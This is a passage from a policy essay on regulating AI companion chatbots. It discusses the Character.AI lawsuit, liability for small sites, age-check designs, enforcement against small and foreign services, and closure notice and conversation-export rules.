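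Competitors can also lobby for a law together. American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government, even when the law they ask for would restrict competition. A company that says competition keeps it from acting alone therefore has a lawful way to ask for a rule that binds its rivals.

### Lawsuits

Companies that haven't signed an industry agreement can still be sued. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer sued Character.AI over his death, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. Google didn't run the app, but it remained a defendant because it allegedly helped develop the technology.

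Because the case was settled in 2026, no jury decided whether the design had caused the death, and later plaintiffs still have to argue that point. A pending suit can still change what companies do, as the suits against OpenAI may have done with GPT-4o. A rival that takes on GPT-4o's most attached users also risks being sued by them, which may make those users less attractive to a large company.

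This threat is weaker for small sites. If a site with 400 users owed each of them $1,000, the total would be $400,000, which would take more than 300 years to cover with Seewa's revenue of $100 a month. A developer in that position can close the site and start again under another name. Suits against the companies behind the site, such as an investor or a supplier that knew about the danger, are more likely to recover money. But even a large defendant can run out of money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows.

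### The case against bans and age checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank behind Ambrose's paper, opposes blanket bans on minors' use of chatbots. It also objects to mandatory ID checks, because every adult has to give up some privacy so that a site can tell which users are children.

That objection is strongest for the worst providers. If a law had required all of Seewa's users to send its developer a passport scan, he could have misused the scans as well as their chats. Large companies can pay a specialist to check ages, while a two-person company may collect the documents itself or give up.

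Lawmakers can reduce this problem by moving the age check away from the chatbot. ITIF has proposed a "child flag" that parents would switch on in a child's device and that apps would have to respect. California's AB 1043 takes a similar approach from January 2027. Operating systems will ask for a user's age at account setup and pass only an age range to apps. A child could still use a parent's phone, but users wouldn't need to show an ID to a companion site.

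Other critics argue that laws can't remove the demand for companionship, because lonely people will find an AI partner whatever the government does. The Chinese users who paid to rebuild lost characters and the Americans who used VPNs to reach Pornhub are evidence for this. Some people will certainly get around any rule.

But a law can reduce harm without ending demand. In the heavy-user example, total harm falls from 100 to 56 if the rival has to make the same 60% cut. Suppose a law imposes this cut on every legal provider, but a tenth of the four leavers' use moves to illegal sites three times as harmful as the original product. Total harm is then 64.8, still far below the 100 without any restraint. The benefit would disappear if half of their use moved to those sites.

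The Chinese figures also suggest that demand depends on convenience. Doubao put a free companion inside an app that hundreds of millions of people already had. When ByteDance asked users to install a separate app, Maoxiang, few seem to have done so. They may have wanted company as much as before, but many evidently didn't want it enough to start again in a new app.

### Reaching the small sites

Half of the heaviest users' time could be enough to reverse the result, so enforcement has to cover small sites as well as big companies. Regulators would first have to find the small sites, most easily by looking where they recruit. OpenCharacter, for example, recruited on Reddit and TikTok. An investigator could follow the recruiting posts, open an account as a 14-year-old and record what the site allows.

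Regulators need to act quickly because new sites can be built quickly. Seewa took three weeks. A regulator that needs a year for each case will mostly punish sites that have already closed. It would need the power to issue quick temporary orders, with a prompt appeal to a court. It would also need the power to pursue the people behind a site when they relaunch it, because some developers sell one product under many names.

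Regulators need help from gatekeepers to act against foreign sites. Britain's Act lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it. Users can easily evade a block with a VPN, but losing payments and search traffic makes it harder for a site to find new users. Regulators should probably act first against services the size of OpenCharacter, which has 100,000 users, and leave a site with 400 users until later unless it is unusually dangerous.

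No regulator can do this for private copies of open-weight models without inspecting people's computers, which would be worse than most of the harm it prevented. A less intrusive approach is to leave home users alone and act against anyone who offers such a model to the public.

### Notice periods and exports

Even a good law can hurt people if companies comply abruptly. China's rules require notice before a service closes but set no minimum period. Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, told the Associated Press that she never got to say goodbye.

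Doubao's three extra months for saving conversations improved on Qwen's deadline, but users could no longer talk to the characters. Character.AI's plan for minors ended the chats more gently, by first reducing their daily time. Lawmakers could require a similar taper, a clear closing date and information about where to find help. If the product is dangerous, a long notice period prolongs the risk, so someone in a crisis should get safeguards at once even if the character remains for another month.

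The Chinese rules also give users the right to copy their conversations, but the *Economic Observer* describes people having to back up tens of thousands of messages by hand. A company could offer them in a single file instead. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, wants platforms to go further and give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters.

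A file of old messages lets users reread them and may make it easier to stop using the app. But if another app can turn the file into a working copy of the character, switching becomes easier, which raises the diversion ratio and gives the new company a very intimate history. That is good for users if the new app is safer than the old one, but bad if they move to a less safe app such as Seewa.

A sensible rule would give every adult a readable copy of their conversations and require companies to help transfer characters, but only to services that have passed a safety assessment. Users could still upload the readable copy wherever they liked. The woman who had recreated her former boyfriend said her conversations with the character had become an addiction and kept her from moving on, so a perfect transfer might have been very bad for her.
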